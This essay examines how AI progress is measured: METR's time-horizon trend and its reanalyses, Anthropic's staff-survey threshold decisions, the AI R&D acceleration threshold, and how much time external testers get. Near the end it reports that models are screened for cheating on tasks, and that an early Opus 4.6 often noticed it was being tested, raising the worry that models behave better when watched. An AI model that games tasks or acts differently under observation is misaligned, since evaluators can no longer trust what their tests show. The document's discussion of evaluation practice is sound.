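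The best models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones quite well. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about 46 hours when Astra came out in September, compared with 24 hours at the original rate of one doubling every seven months.

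The faster rate makes a big difference to forecasts. METR's 2025 paper extrapolated the old trend and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a model would reach 167 hours in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in late 2027 if it doubles every seven. Either date is years earlier than the original forecast, though the trend could slow.

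METR also tested models on judgement-based tasks relevant to AI research. It asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of these designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

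"Not useful" could cover anything from a hopeless design to one that needed another day's work. It would also help to know how many human designs the same staff would reject, since maintainers in METR's earlier study accepted only 68% of human-written fixes. Still, METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to judge whether they would use one. Epoch AI's staff also found that models struggled to turn research ideas into useful experiments.

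Reinforcement learning may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of task, because it needs tasks that a program can score. Nobody can mark a million evaluation designs, and it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. If this is right, a suite of only checkable tasks will make models look closer to doing a researcher's job than they are, however long the tasks are. Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed METR's more creative tests but said much more work is needed.

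### What the reanalyses leave standing

Outside statisticians have gone over METR's data, and the growth trend has held up much better than the individual horizons.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, although they come from a few attempts or an expert's guess, and it ignores failed attempts. Counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

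For example, if METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every task's true length would be half what was measured, and every model's horizon would halve. A rise from two hours to four would become a rise from one hour to two, which is still one doubling over the same period.

An error that grows with task length is more worrying. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would record shorter times for the long tasks than an ordinary professional would need, and the measured trend would be too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data. METR's researchers have raised a similar concern, because they estimated the lengths of most long tasks without timing anyone.

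Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether longer tasks are always harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and fitted it to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between two and 30 minutes long, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. The curve also predicted results better than METR's formula on tasks left out of the fitting.

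A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the January data, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so much of the rise between them was in the flat part of the difficulty curve, where longer tasks are not much harder. More recent growth was in the range where human time is a better guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend publishing the difficulty curve alongside the horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks, because the new tasks may not follow the existing curve.

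*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines another assumption about very long tasks. The hazard is the chance that an agent will go wrong in the next stretch of work, given that it has done everything right so far. If the hazard stays constant, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 25% chance of finishing a 24-hour task and about a 6% chance of finishing a 48-hour one. If the hazard falls as the agent gets further into the task, its chances on long tasks are much better.

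The paper found no evidence in METR's data that the hazard falls as an agent works through a task. But METR records only whether a whole task succeeded, so the analysis has to treat the start of a long task as equivalent to a complete short one. That assumption failed in the paper's controlled experiment. The experiment used two open models on simple tasks without tools, so it doesn't settle whether the hazard falls for agents either. A company that wants to know whether an agent gets more reliable during a task will need records of where in the task the agent fails.

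#### The gap with work inside companies

Ramez Naam objects to how people use the chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

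These ratios are good reason to hesitate before telling a manager that AI can do week-long projects, but they are weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam's comparison converts Epoch AI's capability scores into horizons, so it includes the error in that conversion. The work also differs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and unwritten preferences.

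METR itself has warned about such differences. When it applied its method to other fields, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The models it tested also did much worse when their work was judged as a whole by people rather than by automatic checks. A ratio of 33 is well within the range expected from METR's own results.

The time horizon is therefore still good evidence that models are improving very quickly at well-defined software tasks. It can't establish whether the best model's horizon is 30 hours or 60, and it doesn't predict how much of a particular job a model can take over.

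### When staff opinion decides

Whether a model's time horizon is 30 hours or 60 doesn't matter much to most buyers, but it matters more when a developer has promised stronger safeguards once its models reach a certain level of ability. If a model passes all the relevant tests, the developer needs other evidence to show that the model is still below that level.

Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One threshold in its safety policy was the ability to do the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 system card that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, and that they no longer helped rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that three months of work on the model's tools and harness could turn it into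 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for surveying its staff. They used the model every day on real research, so they saw how it handled unclear instructions and work that lasted days. An automated test with a fixed answer can't include much of that. Anthropic also asked them directly about the job named in the policy, while it would have needed another argument to connect a coding score to that job.

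But 16 people is a small sample. Even if the company had chosen them at random from hundreds of researchers, finding none who held the opposite view would be compatible with up to 17% of the researchers holding it. A larger survey would fix that, but it wouldn't help if the staff shared a mistaken impression, as METR's developers did about how much time AI was saving them. The Opus 4.6 respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%, so they either had very different experiences or were guessing.

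They also had an interest in the outcome. A "yes" could have delayed a product or required costly security measures at the company that paid them, and many of them probably owned shares in it. That doesn't mean they were dishonest, and someone who cares about safety might even lean towards "yes". But a regulator would hardly accept a survey of a drug company's employees as the main evidence that a drug was safe.

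The answers were less reassuring for Claude Mythos Preview two months later. Of 18 people surveyed, one thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of becoming one with three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for the previous model. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

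Following up on surprising answers is sensible, since people may have misread the question. But if Anthropic questions only those who say "yes", some of them will change their minds and nobody who said "no" will have the chance to, so the count of "yes" answers can only go down. Anthropic could avoid this by interviewing everyone, or by having an outsider who doesn't know the answers choose whom to interview.

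Anthropic could also make the survey more like a test by asking staff to write down, before they use a new model, which of next month's research jobs they expect it to finish without help. Someone else could then check what happened. After a few releases, Anthropic would know whose forecasts deserved the most weight and whether the group tended to be too cautious or too confident.

### A threshold based on the pace of research

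The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's work on AI research rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

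This avoids asking whether a model resembles a junior employee, but it requires someone to measure the speed of progress and work out its cause. METR spent several months on that question with unusual access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

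Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the Epoch Capabilities Index about twice as fast as in earlier periods. The index's even spacing comes from Epoch AI's choice of curve, so progress that is twice as fast on this index may not be twice as fast on another scale. A safety rule that depends on a doubling should therefore specify the scale used to measure it.

Outsiders can't check most of the remaining evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the details because rival developers could use them to speed up their own work. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.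 It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A report like this is still better than a staff survey in one respect, because METR chose the questions and could disclose that there were redactions. But readers have to trust METR's judgement much as they would trust an experienced vibe tester's, because they know who formed the opinion and roughly how, but can't repeat the work.

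Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks it already has. The interval runs from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence is compatible with either view. The policy would be easier to apply if it specified which part of the interval counts. If a plausible doubling were enough, Anthropic would have to act now. If the whole interval had to be above two, progress could become much faster before Anthropic had to do anything.

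### How long outside testers get

METR had months for that investigation, but outside testers often have only days to examine a new model before its release. METR's time horizon evaluation normally takes at least one or two weeks. The staff first connect the model to their system, choose a harness and try it on a small set of practice tasks. Then they start six runs of each task in the main suite, about a thousand runs in all.

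Those runs should take about a day, but some have to start again because the software breaks or a task needs repairs. METR then uses AI, keyword searches and people to look for runs in which the model cheated. Several human reviewers check the suspicious ones before METR calculates a horizon. A tester with only a few days would have to skip some of these checks or use fewer tasks, and would be most tempted to drop the longest tasks because they take the most time to run and review.

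For example, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, one early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Since a model might behave better when it thinks it is being tested, Apollo didn't believe it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments. It gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

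More time might not have produced a clear answer, because testers still have no reliable way to stop a model from noticing a test, but Apollo could have tried more realistic situations. A developer can give testers more time by sharing an early version of the model, then letting them repeat the most important tests on the final one. The early results may not apply exactly to the released model, but the testers will already have solved the practical problems that use up their first week.
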